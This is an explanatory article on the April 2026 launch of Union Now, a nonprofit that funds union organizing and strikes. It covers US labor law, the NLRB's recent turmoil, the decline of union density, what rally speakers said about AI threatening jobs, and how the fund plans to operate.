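# The Launch of Union Now and American Labor's Fears about AI, April 2026

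## How American workers form unions, and why few now have one

Union Now is an American nonprofit that raises money for workers who are organizing a union or on strike. Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, launched it at a rally in New York on 12 April 2026 with Senator Bernie Sanders and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. In its report on the rally, Rolling Stone asked whether the American working class can organize before artificial intelligence crushes it. Answering that requires knowing how American workers form unions and why only about one in ten now belongs to one.

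Nelson is international president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA. She began flying for United Airlines in 1996 and drew national attention in January 2019, when she called for a general strike to end a federal government shutdown. Her union has more than 50,000 flight attendants and is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Its biggest organizing target is Delta Air Lines, whose flight attendants have no union.

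Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has served in the Senate since 2007. He ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, and chaired the Senate committee that handles labor law from 2023 to 2025. Mamdani, a democratic socialist, represented part of Queens in the New York State Assembly. He was elected mayor of New York City in November 2025 and took office on 1 January 2026.

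### From the first conversation to a contract

Most private-sector workers organize under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The act does not cover railway and airline workers, government employees, farm workers, domestic workers, supervisors or independent contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013). A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), administers the act. Its general counsel's staff run elections and investigate charges of illegal conduct, and a board of up to five members rules on disputed cases.

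A campaign usually starts with a few coworkers who talk privately about pay, schedules or a bad manager, and then call a union or set up their own. They choose a bargaining unit, the group of workers the union would negotiate for. The unit can cover one store, one occupation or a whole company, as long as its members' pay, duties and working conditions have enough in common. If the employer disputes who belongs in the unit, the NLRB decides.

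The organizers then ask coworkers to sign authorization cards stating that they want the union to represent them. Cards from 30 percent of the unit are enough to petition the NLRB for an election, according to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*. Most organizers wait until they have well over half, because support tends to drop once the employer begins to campaign. An NLRB agent tries to get both sides to agree on the date, the place and the list of voters. If they can't agree, a regional director holds a hearing and sets the terms. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, so if 60 people vote in a unit of 100, 31 votes are enough for it to represent all 100.

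If the union wins the election, the employer must recognize it as the workers' representative. An employer can also recognize a union without an election once a majority of workers have signed cards. If the employer refuses, workers can petition for an election or may be able to strike for recognition, according to the Department of Labor's *Basic Steps to Forming a Union* (2024). Employers and unions have long disagreed about which route is fairer. Employers argue that organizers can pressure people into signing cards and that workers hear only the union's side. Unions reply that the employer has far more access to voters during an election campaign and can frighten them. Research reviewed by the Congressional Research Service found that unions start more campaigns, and win more of them, where the employer must accept cards.

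Once a union is recognized, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. Neither side has to agree to the other's terms, so an employer can delay a first contract for years without openly refusing to talk.

A strike is a union's main way to put pressure on an employer, but since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, employers have been free to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. These strikers legally remain employees and have a claim on suitable jobs that open up later, but the employer need not dismiss a replacement to make room. Workers who strike against an employer's illegal conduct, however, can reclaim their jobs when they offer to return, even if the employer has to let replacements go. Which rule applies often depends on a ruling that comes long after the strike began, so workers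 may walk out without knowing which one protects them. Strikers also lose their wages from the first day, apart from any strike pay their union provides.

### Airlines and railways

Nelson's own members organize under a different law, the Railway Labor Act, which Congress passed in 1926 and extended to airlines in 1936. A separate agency, the National Mediation Board, runs the elections, and each bargaining unit covers an entire occupation across the carrier's American network. Organizers therefore cannot start with one airport where support is strong and build from there. They need cards from at least half of all the airline's flight attendants before a vote can take place.

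The rules on strikes are stricter too. While the parties negotiate a contract, both must keep existing pay and conditions unchanged. If talks stall, federal mediators take over, and the statute sets no limit on how long mediation lasts. The mediators offer binding arbitration only when they decide they can do no more, and if either side declines it, they release the parties from mediation. The union may strike after a further 30-day cooling-off period. The president can appoint an emergency board, which delays the strike by about another 60 days, and Congress can impose a settlement, as it did on the railway unions in December 2022.

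Even so, union density, the share of wage and salary workers who belong to a union, is far higher in these industries. *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* (Romero and Whittaker, 2023) reports that it was 40.7 percent in airlines and railways in 2022, compared with 5.7 percent in the rest of the private sector. The delays and uncertainty workers face before they can strike evidently have not kept unions out of these industries. But the comparison does not show that the Railway Labor Act is a better law for organizing, since many of these unions established themselves generations ago at a small number of large carriers.

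### What happens when an employer breaks the law

Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer may argue against a union but may not fire people for organizing, threaten to close a workplace if the union wins, or promise benefits to those who vote no. These acts are unfair labor practices, and a worker or union has six months to file a charge with the NLRB.

Staff in a regional office investigate the charge. If they find merit in it, they should issue a complaint. The case then goes to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the decision may be appealed to the board in Washington and then to a federal appeals court. The hard part of a firing case is proving motive. The general counsel has to show that union activity played a part in the firing, and the employer can still win by proving that it would have fired the person anyway. The journalist Hamilton Nolan told David Roberts,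 host of the podcast *Volts*, that bosses commonly fire an organizer and then cite something like arriving one minute late.

A fired worker who wins can get the job back, with back pay and interest, minus anything earned elsewhere in the meantime. The act provides for no fines or punitive damages. Undocumented workers can vote and organize but, under a Supreme Court ruling, cannot collect back pay. An employer that fires a leading organizer therefore risks having to pay one person's lost wages, probably years later. By then, the coworkers will have voted without the organizer and may have concluded that organizing could get them fired too. In early March 2026, the NLRB had 17,000 open charges, nearly 10,000 of them more than six months old, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Transfers Raft of Open Cases in Bid to Manage Backlog*.

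The NLRB has stronger tools, but they apply to few cases. It can ask a federal judge to order an employer to bargain while the case continues, though Law360's *6th Circ. Won't Rethink NLRB Injunction Standard Shift* reports that the Sixth Circuit appeals court has made those orders harder to win. The board can also order bargaining itself when an employer breaks the law before an election. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court left in place one such order against Cemex, a building-materials company, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*.

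### The labor board since January 2025

In January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) whose term ran until 2028. Her removal left the board with two members, one short of the three it needs to decide a case. Former agency officials told the news site NOTUS that an employer that lost before an administrative law judge could then appeal and leave the case unresolved. The board was able to rule again almost a year later, when two Republicans took their seats on 7 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026).

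Organizing through the agency fell in the meantime. *State of the Unions*, a University of California survey by McBride, Zepeda-Millán and colleagues, counts 1,942 union petitions for new elections in 2025, down from 2,371 in 2024. In California, petitions that reached a vote took an average of 22 days longer to resolve.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favors unions, examined about 41,000 closed cases in *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges Alleging Employers Engaged in Unfair Labor Practices* (2026). Between January 2025 and April 2026, the NLRB dismissed 34.7 percent of the charges that unions filed against employers, compared with 20.5 percent in 2024. The dismissal rate for charges that individual workers filed against employers rose from 56.7 to 67.4 percent, while dismissals of workers' charges against unions hardly changed. The agency lost more than 150 employees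 in 2025 and hired eight. Since December 2025 it has also required people to send supporting documents within two weeks of filing most charges, or face having the charge dismissed.

The agency's leaders describe the same period as a cleanup. By June 2026 the board had cut its own pending cases from 591 to 381, according to the NLRB's *ICYMI* (2026). Crystal Carey, the general counsel, told Congress that her staff were closing cases faster than new ones arrived, although she too complained of a shortage of field staff. Bloomberg Law found that the new intake procedure had led to some mistaken dismissals, so weaker charges do not explain the whole rise in the dismissal rate. The higher rate alone does not show how many good charges are failing, since nobody outside the agency has reviewed the merits of each one.

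The larger change may come through the board's rulings. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, giving the party a 3-1 majority and the votes to overturn earlier decisions, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026). In *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions* (2026), the electrical workers' union UE cites a count of 28 precedents that the Republican members had marked for reconsideration, on subjects from elections to remedies. They reversed the first on 23 September, reducing workers' leeway for angry outbursts on a picket line, Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports.

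The board has probably also lost its independence from the White House. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that a president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The case did not concern the NLRB, and Wilcox could still argue that the board is different because it mostly judges disputes. The law firm Proskauer, in *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026), considers that argument unlikely to succeed and expects that each new administration may be able to replace the board's members immediately. A future president who favors unions would have the same power.

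### How many workers belong

Official figures on union membership come from a monthly household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 14.7 million wage and salary workers, or 10.0 percent, were union members in 2025. The rate was 32.9 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. The rate was lowest in finance, at 0.8 percent, and not much higher in insurance and in professional and technical services.

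Another 1.8 million people worked under a union contract without having joined the union, bringing the number of represented workers to 16.5 million, or 11.2 percent of the total. Press reports and advocates sometimes confuse the number of members with the number of represented workers. For example, Nelson (2026) writes in *How to Win the Next 250 Years for the Working Class* that barely one worker in ten has a union at their job. That is the membership rate; the share with a union at their job is closer to one in nine.

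Comparisons with the 1950s need more care because the bureau's comparable series begins in 1983. Romero and Whittaker use an older series that measures union members as a share of nonfarm employment, and that share is above 30 percent in every year from 1943 to 1960. Mayer (2004), in *Union Membership Trends in the United States*, measures them as a share of all employed workers, including farm workers, and finds a peak of 28.3 percent in 1954. The number of union members kept rising with the workforce until 1979, when it reached 21.0 million, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership, coverage, density, and employment among all wage and salary workers* also shows.

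| Year | Union members | Density | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | 33.5% | Nonfarm employment | Romero and Whittaker |
| 1954 | – | 28.3% | All employed workers | Mayer |
| 1979 | 21.0 million | 24.1% | Wage and salary workers | Economic Policy Institute |
| 1983 | 17.7 million | 20.1% | Wage and salary workers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 14.7 million | 10.0% | Wage and salary workers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

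On any of these measures, union density has fallen by well over half since the 1950s. Almost all of the recent fall has been in the private sector. Romero and Whittaker find that between 1984 and 2022, density dropped from 14.7 to 5.7 percent among private workers outside airlines and railways, but only from 35.7 to 33.2 percent in government.

### Why the share fell

Trade and plant closures are the most familiar explanation for the decline. Heavily unionized factories shut or moved abroad, and the jobs that replaced them were mostly in services. Nelson blames "lopsided trade deals" for part of the loss. Nolan accepts that the factories went but thinks the main question is why unions did not organize the new jobs. He points out that the Teamsters went from driving horse-drawn wagons to driving trucks. The election figures give him some support. The number of union elections has fallen in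 every private industry, so a shift of jobs from one industry to another cannot fully explain the decline.

Nolan mainly blames employer opposition. He says businesses set out to weaken labor law after the Second World War, and in the 1960s and 1970s perfected the use of consultants to talk or scare workers out of unionizing. The Center for American Progress cites a 2019 report that unions or workers charged employers with breaking the law in 41.5 percent of election campaigns, though a charge is not a finding of guilt. The resilience of public-sector unions fits Nolan's explanation, since government agencies seldom fight union drives the way companies do. It fits the trade explanation equally well, because local public services such as firefighting can't be moved abroad.

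Employers have a simpler explanation. They say some workers decide against unions because members pay dues and higher union wages may mean fewer union jobs. But Nelson points out that about 70 percent of Americans approve of unions. Approving of unions in a poll is easier than joining one, though, and the figure doesn't show how many people would vote for a union in their own workplace.

Nelson dates the assault from the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, and some legal scholars also give that act much of the blame. It barred unions from striking or boycotting one company to put pressure on another, and it let states outlaw contracts that require every worker in a unit to pay toward the union. The timing fits this view poorly, because union density stayed above 30 percent for thirteen years after the act passed. Any damage must have come slowly, perhaps as industry moved to states that had outlawed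 these contracts.

The effect of the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike is similarly hard to isolate. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 strikers, and Nelson argues that companies took this as permission to attack their own unions. Companies had been legally free to replace strikers since 1938, so if she is right, the firings made them more willing to do it. Union density fell from 23.0 percent in 1980 to 20.1 percent in 1983, but there was also a deep recession in those years, and the survey used to measure density changed. Nelson herself writes that unions were already in decline when Reagan took office.

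Nelson and Nolan both partly blame the unions. Nelson says that too many came to treat membership "like an insurance policy", and Nolan describes a "bunker mentality" in which they organized only where it was safe. This explanation is the most hopeful for a project like Union Now, because unions can change their habits and budgets without waiting for Congress.

The legal scholar Ahmed White thinks nearly everyone mentioned above has the history wrong. In *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism* (2026), he argues that the 1930s system most of labor's supporters want to restore led unions toward collapse, because it offered workers better pay and benefits in return for leaving control of the workplace to management, and allowed only tame strikes. He has more evidence for the collapse than for its cause. Strikes of more than 1,000 workers fell from 381 in 1970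 to about 33 in 2023. Union elections averaged over 7,500 a year in the 1970s but have not passed 2,000 a year since 2009, even under the Biden administration, whose labor board did about as much for organizers as the existing law allowed.

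## The rally of 12 April 2026 and what its speakers said about AI

Union Now held its launch on a Sunday afternoon at Terminal 5, a music venue in the Hell's Kitchen neighborhood of Manhattan. Admission was free, and people signed up through Friends of Bernie Sanders, the senator's campaign committee, according to Hoodline's *Bernie And Mamdani Bring Union Heat To Midtown Labor Rally* (2026). Common Dreams (2026) and several other outlets also name Terminal 5, but People's World's *Weingarten, AFA's Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit* puts the crowd on a Hudson River pier. The city's transcript suggests the rally was indoors, since Mamdani told the audience that he was looking out on "a room full of New Yorkers" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Delivers Remarks With Senator Bernie Sanders*, 2026).

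The singer-songwriter Josh Ritter played first, and Nelson joined him for Woody Guthrie's "This Land Is Your Land". Jacob Fuller wrote in Rolling Stone's *Can America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?* that the duet recalled a time when unions and the left had far more influence over national affairs.

Nelson hosted the afternoon rally and drew attention to the campaign at Delta. Her union's parent, CWA, names four other union speakers: Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Connor Spence, president of the Amazon Labor Union; Ardist Brown, an executive board member of the service workers' local 32BJ; and Sara David-Hess, vice president of the Writers Guild of America East. Sanders spoke last. The labor journalist and activist Hamilton Nolan also attended. Whitney Curry Wimbish, who covered the rally for The American Prospect, lists him among Union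 Now's founders.

### What the workers asked for

Workers from Delta, Amazon, Starbucks, REI, Wells Fargo, Microsoft, Whole Foods and New York University spoke for much of the program. Some had been organizing for years without any response from management, Wimbish reports. Others were angry at how little their employers cared about their safety.

Steve Buckley, who works at the outdoor-goods retailer REI in SoHo, said the union drive there began during the pandemic, when customers who refused to wear masks were threatening the staff. Ten more stores have since organized, and Buckley said REI had responded with targeted firings and unexplained mass layoffs. When people ask why he doesn't find a better job, he tells them he is getting one by organizing the job he has. A school paraprofessional who was campaigning for a raise said it was hard to live in New York on $30,000 a year.

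Several speakers said workers struggle to find the money and time to organize. Brittany Norris, a Delta flight attendant on the organizing committee, said strikes and public actions cost money and take a lot of the workers' time. Jerome Sloss, who delivers packages for Amazon and belongs to the Teamsters, said that when he tries to persuade coworkers, "too often the cost of living and exhaustion drowns out my words". He told the audience that rallies would achieve nothing unless workers were willing to strike.

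Weingarten described a problem that arises after a union wins recognition. She said her federation had organized 283 new bargaining units since 2022, and 76 of them, more than a quarter, still had no first contract. Those workers have already persuaded their colleagues to unionize, and now they need a way to hold out while the employer delays.

Reporters quoted none of these workers on AI. Two people on the program had jobs that AI could plausibly take over in part. Brett Wilcox makes video games, and Talha Rahman is a union steward among The New York Times's technology staff. CWA reported only that the two talked about forming their unions.

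### AI in the speeches

Most of Mamdani's speech was a tribute to New York as a "union town". He credited union steelworkers and bricklayers with the Empire State Building and union stagehands with Broadway. He recalled joining the city's striking nurses on their picket line with Sanders, and said the nurses had won because they stood together and that no politician had handed them the victory. He also pointed to the post of deputy mayor for economic justice, which he had created and given to Julie Su, who ran the US Labor Department under President Biden.

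He then turned to Union Now. He called higher union density the most effective tool against income inequality, and said the new group would provide resources for organizing drives and strikes, which can be "lonely work." "This moment demands nothing less," he said. "AI and robots are coming for human jobs." He also cited eroding worker protections and companies that rely on exploitation.

That was the speech's only sentence about AI. Mamdani gave no figures, named no occupations and proposed no AI policy. He offered AI as one of several reasons workers need help now. News outlets picked out the line, and it spread much more widely than anything he said about the nurses.

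Sanders was more specific. According to the Guardian's report of the rally, which Ubirata Online republished, he pointed to the money that billionaires such as Elon Musk are putting into AI and robots to replace workers, and to Jeff Bezos's effort to raise $100 billion to buy and automate manufacturing companies. The Bezos plan is good evidence of what investors hope to do, but it had become public too recently to be evidence that factory workers had already lost jobs to it.

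Sanders used these examples as part of a larger complaint about concentrated wealth. He said that Musk owns more than the bottom 53 percent of Americans combined, and that 938 American billionaires grew $1.5 trillion richer in 2025. He warned that "the worst is yet to come" without a transformation of the economic and political systems. He wanted a rebuilt union movement, a Democratic Party that belongs to the working class, and an end to the influence of super PACs, the groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Wimbish's account of the speech covers only wealth and power, not AI.

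### What the crowd said

Nearly everything known about the crowd's view of AI comes from Fuller, who talked to people at the rally and found "a mix of concern and outrage" about automation. A member of a carpenters' union told him AI would hit like a "freight train" in the coming years, and worried that neither party had offered workers a way through it. About halfway through the rally, a man near Fuller shouted "Fuck Sam Altman", referring to the chief executive of OpenAI, and people applauded.

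Wimbish, People's World and CWA also described the afternoon, but none mentioned AI. Wimbish found the room "loud, cheerful, and determined". The difference probably reflects what each writer was looking for. Fuller was writing about automation, and people who talk about AI to a reporter interested in it may have come to the rally for other reasons. The shout is harder to dismiss, because it came during a rally about union funding and the people nearby liked it.

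### Sanders's interview with Rolling Stone

Fuller interviewed Sanders after the rally and began with the decline of unions. Sanders first blamed trade policy, naming NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and the permanent normal trade relations that Congress granted China in 2000. He said the two measures together closed many thousands of factories and destroyed millions of decent jobs, many of them union jobs.

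Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate labor committee, then blamed employers. He said that he is on the phone almost every week with workers who are trying to organize or get a contract, and that companies break the law every day with impunity. He wants legislation to stop them. Unlike Nelson and Nolan, he put none of the blame on unions, and he was confident that they could recover.

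Fuller next asked whether robots would do the manufacturing jobs that politicians hope to bring back to the United States. The question matters for unions because they were once strongest in factories. Some observers expect most of the returning work to be automated, and point to China's "lights out" factories, which need so few people that the lights can stay off. Sanders called AI and robotics "the most consequential, by far, industrial revolution in the history of the world", and said it made the move from agriculture to industry look "slow and tepid". He did not say what he expected to happen to the manufacturing jobs.

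Sanders's comparison is mainly about speed. The move from farms to factories took several generations, so many families adjusted when children took different work from their parents. A much faster change would reach people mid-career, when they have mortgages and their skills are no longer in demand. Sanders offered no evidence in the interview that AI is moving that fast, and his claim is as much a forecast as a description.

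Sanders was more interested in who would gain from AI. He said the billionaires investing in it want to "throw workers out on the street and reduce labor costs", but that the same technology could raise everyone's standard of living. When Fuller pressed him on whether job losses were inevitable, Sanders again declined to predict, and asked what would be wrong with robots that let someone work 20 hours a week instead of 40 for the same pay.

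Suppose two people each earn $1,000 for a 40-hour week, and a robot doubles what they produce in an hour. The employer now needs 40 hours of work instead of 80. Each person could work 20 hours for the same $1,000, taking the whole gain as free time, or the employer could dismiss one of them and save $1,000 a week. The machine and the output are the same either way, which is why Sanders thinks the distribution of the gains is a political matter that has little to do with the technology.

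Sanders did not address the employer's side of his example. An employer who still pays $2,000 a week for the same output gains nothing and has to pay for the robot as well. Few companies would buy one on those terms, so in practice workers and owners would have to divide the savings. Sanders's own proposals are more modest. His office published a list of demands on AI that includes a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, which would raise hourly pay by a quarter instead of doubling it. The list also includes profit sharing, seats for workers on corporate boards and a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers with machines. The tax could matter where a machine takes over a whole job, because a shorter week would not help the person who lost it.

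Sanders then called President Trump an authoritarian, but said democracy was also in danger from a campaign finance system in which billionaires buy the candidates they want. He considers the union movement the strongest force available to oppose them, which gives him a reason to rebuild unions even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Fuller's last question was about the "abundance" wing of the Democratic Party, which wants to cut regulation so that the country can build more, and more cheaply. Many of its supporters distrust unions and argue that they raise prices. Sanders said he had been a mayor for eight years and agreed that bureaucracy often slows things down unnecessarily. But he called it "an absurd idea" that deregulation alone would solve the working class's problems. He wants a union-led movement to fight for health care for all, a living minimum wage and millions of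 affordable homes.

He responded to the criticism about costs by saying that an efficient government needs a "dedicated, well-paid, well-motivated workforce". This answers the charge that public employees are slow, but he did not address the critics' claim that union wages make housing or transit more expensive to build. Sanders's promise of millions of affordable homes makes that claim hard for him to avoid.

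Sanders also said he would hold an event on AI and robotics in Washington that Thursday. Leaders of many of the country's biggest unions joined him there to denounce "AI oligarchs", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

### Nelson's case for Union Now

None of the remarks reporters quoted from Nelson mention AI. She told Fuller after the event that she wanted to give organizers time. If they did not have to pick up another shift or a second job, she said, "they can focus on the organizing, they can win". She told Wimbish that "our world is screwed up because union density is so low", and called the lack of a national strike fund "a fundamental roadblock to organizing". She singled out Musk in her speech, but People's World reports this as a point about bosses rich enough to outlast a union for years.

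She also told the audience that 70 percent of workers want a union and 10 percent have one. The 70 percent is actually the share of Americans who approve of unions. Wimbish cites a better measure of demand, the Economic Policy Institute's estimate that 60 million workers would join a union if they could. That is about four in ten wage and salary workers at 2025 employment levels, and still four times the number of union members.

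CWA's and Daly's descriptions of Union Now's mission share Nelson's emphasis, and neither mentions AI. CWA writes that the group exists to support workers who are organizing or striking for fair contracts. *Sanders and Mamdani back launch of nonprofit to support union organizing and strikes* (Daly, 2026) adds that it is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity, meant to help unions coordinate large campaigns against major employers.

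Reporters quoted only a little of what Nelson said while hosting that afternoon, so she may well have mentioned AI on stage. But in a late June essay on why the country needs Union Now, she wrote that the group's purpose was to raise union density by enlarging the pool of resources for workers. She again left AI out, so the founding case for the group evidently does not depend on it.

Mamdani gave AI as a reason for Union Now's urgency. Fuller wrote that many labor leaders, facing automation and fears of job losses in every sector, want more power over policy, and that organizations like Union Now hope to provide support. His headline presented this as a race between organizing and AI.

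### The argument inside the headline

Nobody at the rally laid out the reasoning behind that race from start to finish. For Union Now to help American workers organize before AI overwhelms them, four things would have to be true:

1. Lack of money is a main obstacle to organizing.
2. AI will displace many workers soon.
3. Unions can grow in time.
4. Organized workers could change how AI is used and who gains from it.

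Nelson's case rests on the claim about money, and Norris and Sloss gave it some support from experience. But she also told the rally that even if unions spent all their money on organizing, "it wouldn't be enough". If she is right, a new charity that relies on donations would have to raise an enormous amount, or spend it far more effectively than unions do. Weingarten's 76 units without a contract raise a further doubt, since an employer that can delay indefinitely may be able to outlast even a well-funded campaign.

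Mamdani said that AI threatens jobs. Sanders has gone much further, and his office has released a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. His opinion piece *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 79 percent of voters were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI, and 56 percent worried that they or a relative would lose a job within a year. These figures measure fear, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own risk.

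Speakers at the rally offered the least evidence for their hope that unions can grow in time. Richard Bensinger, another founder of Union Now and a former organizing director of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told Wimbish that he saw "a perfect storm of anger among young people". There is also a precedent from the 1930s, when union density was low and a few established unions paid for the campaigns that organized the car and steel industries. Sanders, Union Now's most prominent supporter, has a plan on AI that calls for more than doubling union membership, which would mean adding about 15 million members. But he expects to do this by passing the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen organizing rights, so he is counting on Congress as well as on donations.

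In asking who benefits, Sanders assumed that organized workers could change the answer. They might do so through contracts with employers or through new laws. Winning new laws may take fewer union members than winning contracts, because voters who will never join a union can still press Congress to act.

If AI displaces workers quickly, they have strong reason to organize but very little time to do it. If it displaces them slowly, unions have decades to grow and the headline is no longer urgent, though Nelson's complaint about low wages and weak unions would still stand.

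Fast displacement would also weaken the workers who do organize. Their bargaining leverage depends on how much a strike hurts the employer compared with how much it hurts them. A strike fund reduces the workers' losses, but no amount of strike pay can restore their leverage if machines can do their jobs and the employer barely notices a walkout.

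## What Union Now pays for and who runs it

Union Now collects donations from the public and plans to pass them on as grants to individual workers. Nelson argues for it by pointing out that employers can usually hold out longer than their employees. At the launch, she said that "the boss has all the power to starve workers during a fight", according to Common Dreams. The grants are meant to let workers hold out longer, while unions still run the campaigns and negotiate the contracts.

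### From the donor to the worker

Donors can give through ActBlue, an online payment service that many Democratic campaigns and progressive charities use. They can also give by check, bank transfer or stock, according to *Union Now Is America's New Strike Fund*, a post by Omaha Steve (2026) on the forum Democratic Underground. Accepting stock suggests that the group hopes for some wealthy donors as well as many small ones.

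Unions may also contribute. A spokesman told Wimbish that several had expressed interest. She thinks Union Now probably needs money from major unions as well as from thousands of people who make small online donations to Sanders, Mamdani and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In April it was unclear whether these politicians would lend the group their mailing lists. The lists could help it more than their speeches, since the people on them already give money to similar causes.

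Some of the grants would go to workers who are organizing while still employed. Someone with a second job on weekends could give up those shifts, receive roughly the lost wages, and spend the time talking to coworkers.

Other grants would support people whose employers illegally fired them for organizing, while they contest the firing or look for other work. The NLRB can take years to decide whether a firing was illegal, and these workers need money for rent before then. Union Now will therefore have to judge cases itself on incomplete evidence, and some of its money will probably go to people who later lose their NLRB cases.

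The rest would go to strikers, but Nelson has described the eligible strikes in two ways. At the rally, she said the group would support strikes for recognition "and contract strikes too", People's World reports. In her June essay, she mentions only strikes for recognition and for first contracts. The narrower version would exclude members of established unions striking over a contract renewal. That limit would be sensible because those workers usually have a strike fund already.

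The 4,000 graduate student workers who walked out at Harvard on 21 April 2026 would not qualify for Union Now's support under the wording in Nelson's essay. Harvard's student workers won their first contract in 2020, and they belong to the United Auto Workers, which has a large strike fund of its own. *The Strike Fund America Never Had* (2026), published by Our Revolution Media, a supporter of Union Now, still presents the strike as exactly the kind of contest Union Now was built for. Many of the teaching fellows earn $26,300 a year, and the university has an endowment of $56.9 billion.

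Workers will have to apply for grants. In April Union Now was still deciding how to approve applications and was considering giving that job to a workers' council. Nelson said the group would keep its overhead low, see how much it had raised after four to six weeks, and then start sending out money. She named workers at Amazon, Delta and Starbucks as likely early recipients, because she thinks big wins there would help every other campaign. Sanders told Wimbish that the project would help workers "both financially and legally", but Nelson did not include lawyers in her list of uses for the money.

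Paying people who are about to vote on a union also carries some legal risk. In *NLRB v. Town & Country Electric* (1995), the Supreme Court held that workers can keep the protection of labor law even while a union pays them to organize. But in *NLRB v. Savair* (1973), it had ruled against a union that offered to waive its joining fee for workers who signed up before the election, because the offer could buy support. An employer might argue that Union Now's grants could do the same. Paying a few committed organizers for their time would be safer than spreading money among the voters.

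### Strike funds, volunteers and online appeals

A union's own strike fund comes from dues that members pay while they are working. When they strike, the union pays them a set amount each week, often only if they do picket duty. The money is fairly predictable, and the members who paid it have a claim on it. But the fund's size depends on how many members the union has and how long they have been paying. Our Revolution Media contrasts the Machinists' fairly strong reserves with the very limited resources of new unions at companies like Amazon and Starbucks. Most unions do not collect dues from new members until they have a first contract, so the workers who most need a strike fund have had no chance to build one.

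Union Now would raise money from people who may never belong to a union and spend it on workers who have not paid dues. It could therefore grow before union membership does. But its donors can stop giving at any time, and the workers who need the money have no contractual right to it.

The Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee (EWOC) mainly offers advice. The Democratic Socialists of America and the electrical workers' union UE set it up, and its volunteers teach workers the basics of forming a union and help them begin. A volunteer can show a barista how to map out which coworkers might support a union, but cannot replace the barista's wages. EWOC's budget is small, and its *Help support workers organize* (2026) sets a goal of $20,000 in donations by the end of the year. In an earlier appeal on ActBlue, EWOC promised to give $500 to one active strike fund and let donors vote on which.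 Nelson told Wimbish that she sees EWOC as a partner. The two would fit together well because Union Now could pay for the hours that workers spend organizing with EWOC's help.

Union Now most closely resembles the online fundraisers already used to support a single group of workers, such as Lancaster's *Support Local Progress Guild's One Day Strike* on GoFundMe. Jaz Brisack, who cofounded the union at Starbucks, relied on such fundraisers when the company fired organizers. In *What Starbucks Taught Me About Union-Busting*, Brisack (2026) writes that some did well, including one for the union's first walkout, over Covid safety, and one for a store manager fired for whistleblowing. Others struggled, including one that too many people depended on after Starbucks closed all its stores in Ithaca, New York, where every store had unionized.

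Brisack's examples show that with separate appeals, donors respond to a striking story about one person, while people in a large group who have all lost their jobs may each get very little. A pooled fund could send money where the need was greatest, including to workers whose stories never spread online. But whoever runs the fund would choose the recipients instead of the donors, so Union Now's rules for choosing them matter a lot.

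### The founders

Nelson conceived the project. She has led her union since 2014, according to CUNY TV's *AFA-CWA Union Leader Sara Nelson on Labor Solidarity*. Brisack says Nelson leads Union Now with Faye Guenther, president of United Food and Commercial Workers Local 3000, a large local based in Washington State.

Bensinger, the former AFL-CIO organizing director, later advised the baristas who began the Starbucks campaign. Jon Hiatt was the federation's general counsel and then its chief of staff. Wimbish also names Courtney Laudick, a lobbyist for the union National Nurses United, and Evan Sutton, national organizer of #TeslaTakedown, a protest campaign against Elon Musk's car company.

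Reports differ on the role of the journalist Hamilton Nolan. Wimbish includes him among the activists who helped form the group, but LRI Online's *Big Labor's New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026) quotes him as saying that he has "no formal role" and has only been "helping informally" to get it started. Both accounts can be true if Wimbish used "helped form" loosely. Nolan is the better source on his own position, so he is best described as an informal helper who also promotes the group. Nolan (2026) announced it in his newsletter the day before the rally, under the title *How To Put Money Directly Into Union Power*.

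The founders know organizing and labor law well, and some of them have a stake in the campaigns that may be funded first. Nelson's union is trying to organize Delta, and Bensinger has been close to the Starbucks campaign since it began. Experienced organizers usually have ties to the biggest campaigns, but those ties are a good reason for Union Now to let people without them decide on grants. A workers' council could do that if its members came from many workplaces and had the power to turn the founders down.

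### What a charity may pay a striker

Daly reports that Nelson said Union Now was launching as a 501(c)(3), and Weingarten called it one at the rally. Their statements show what the founders intend but do not prove that the Internal Revenue Service has approved the group. A new organization has 27 months to apply, and approval is then normally retroactive to the date it was founded.

Union Now's tax status gives it access to money that unions cannot easily get. Unions fall under a different section of the tax code, 501(c)(5), according to the donors' guide Giving Compass. Foundations cannot give to unions, and individuals cannot deduct gifts to them from their taxable income, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Worker Rights*. For example, a donor could not deduct $1,000 given to the Amazon Labor Union, but could generally deduct the same amount given to a 501(c)(3) that supports Amazon workers,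 provided they did not direct the money to a particular worker.

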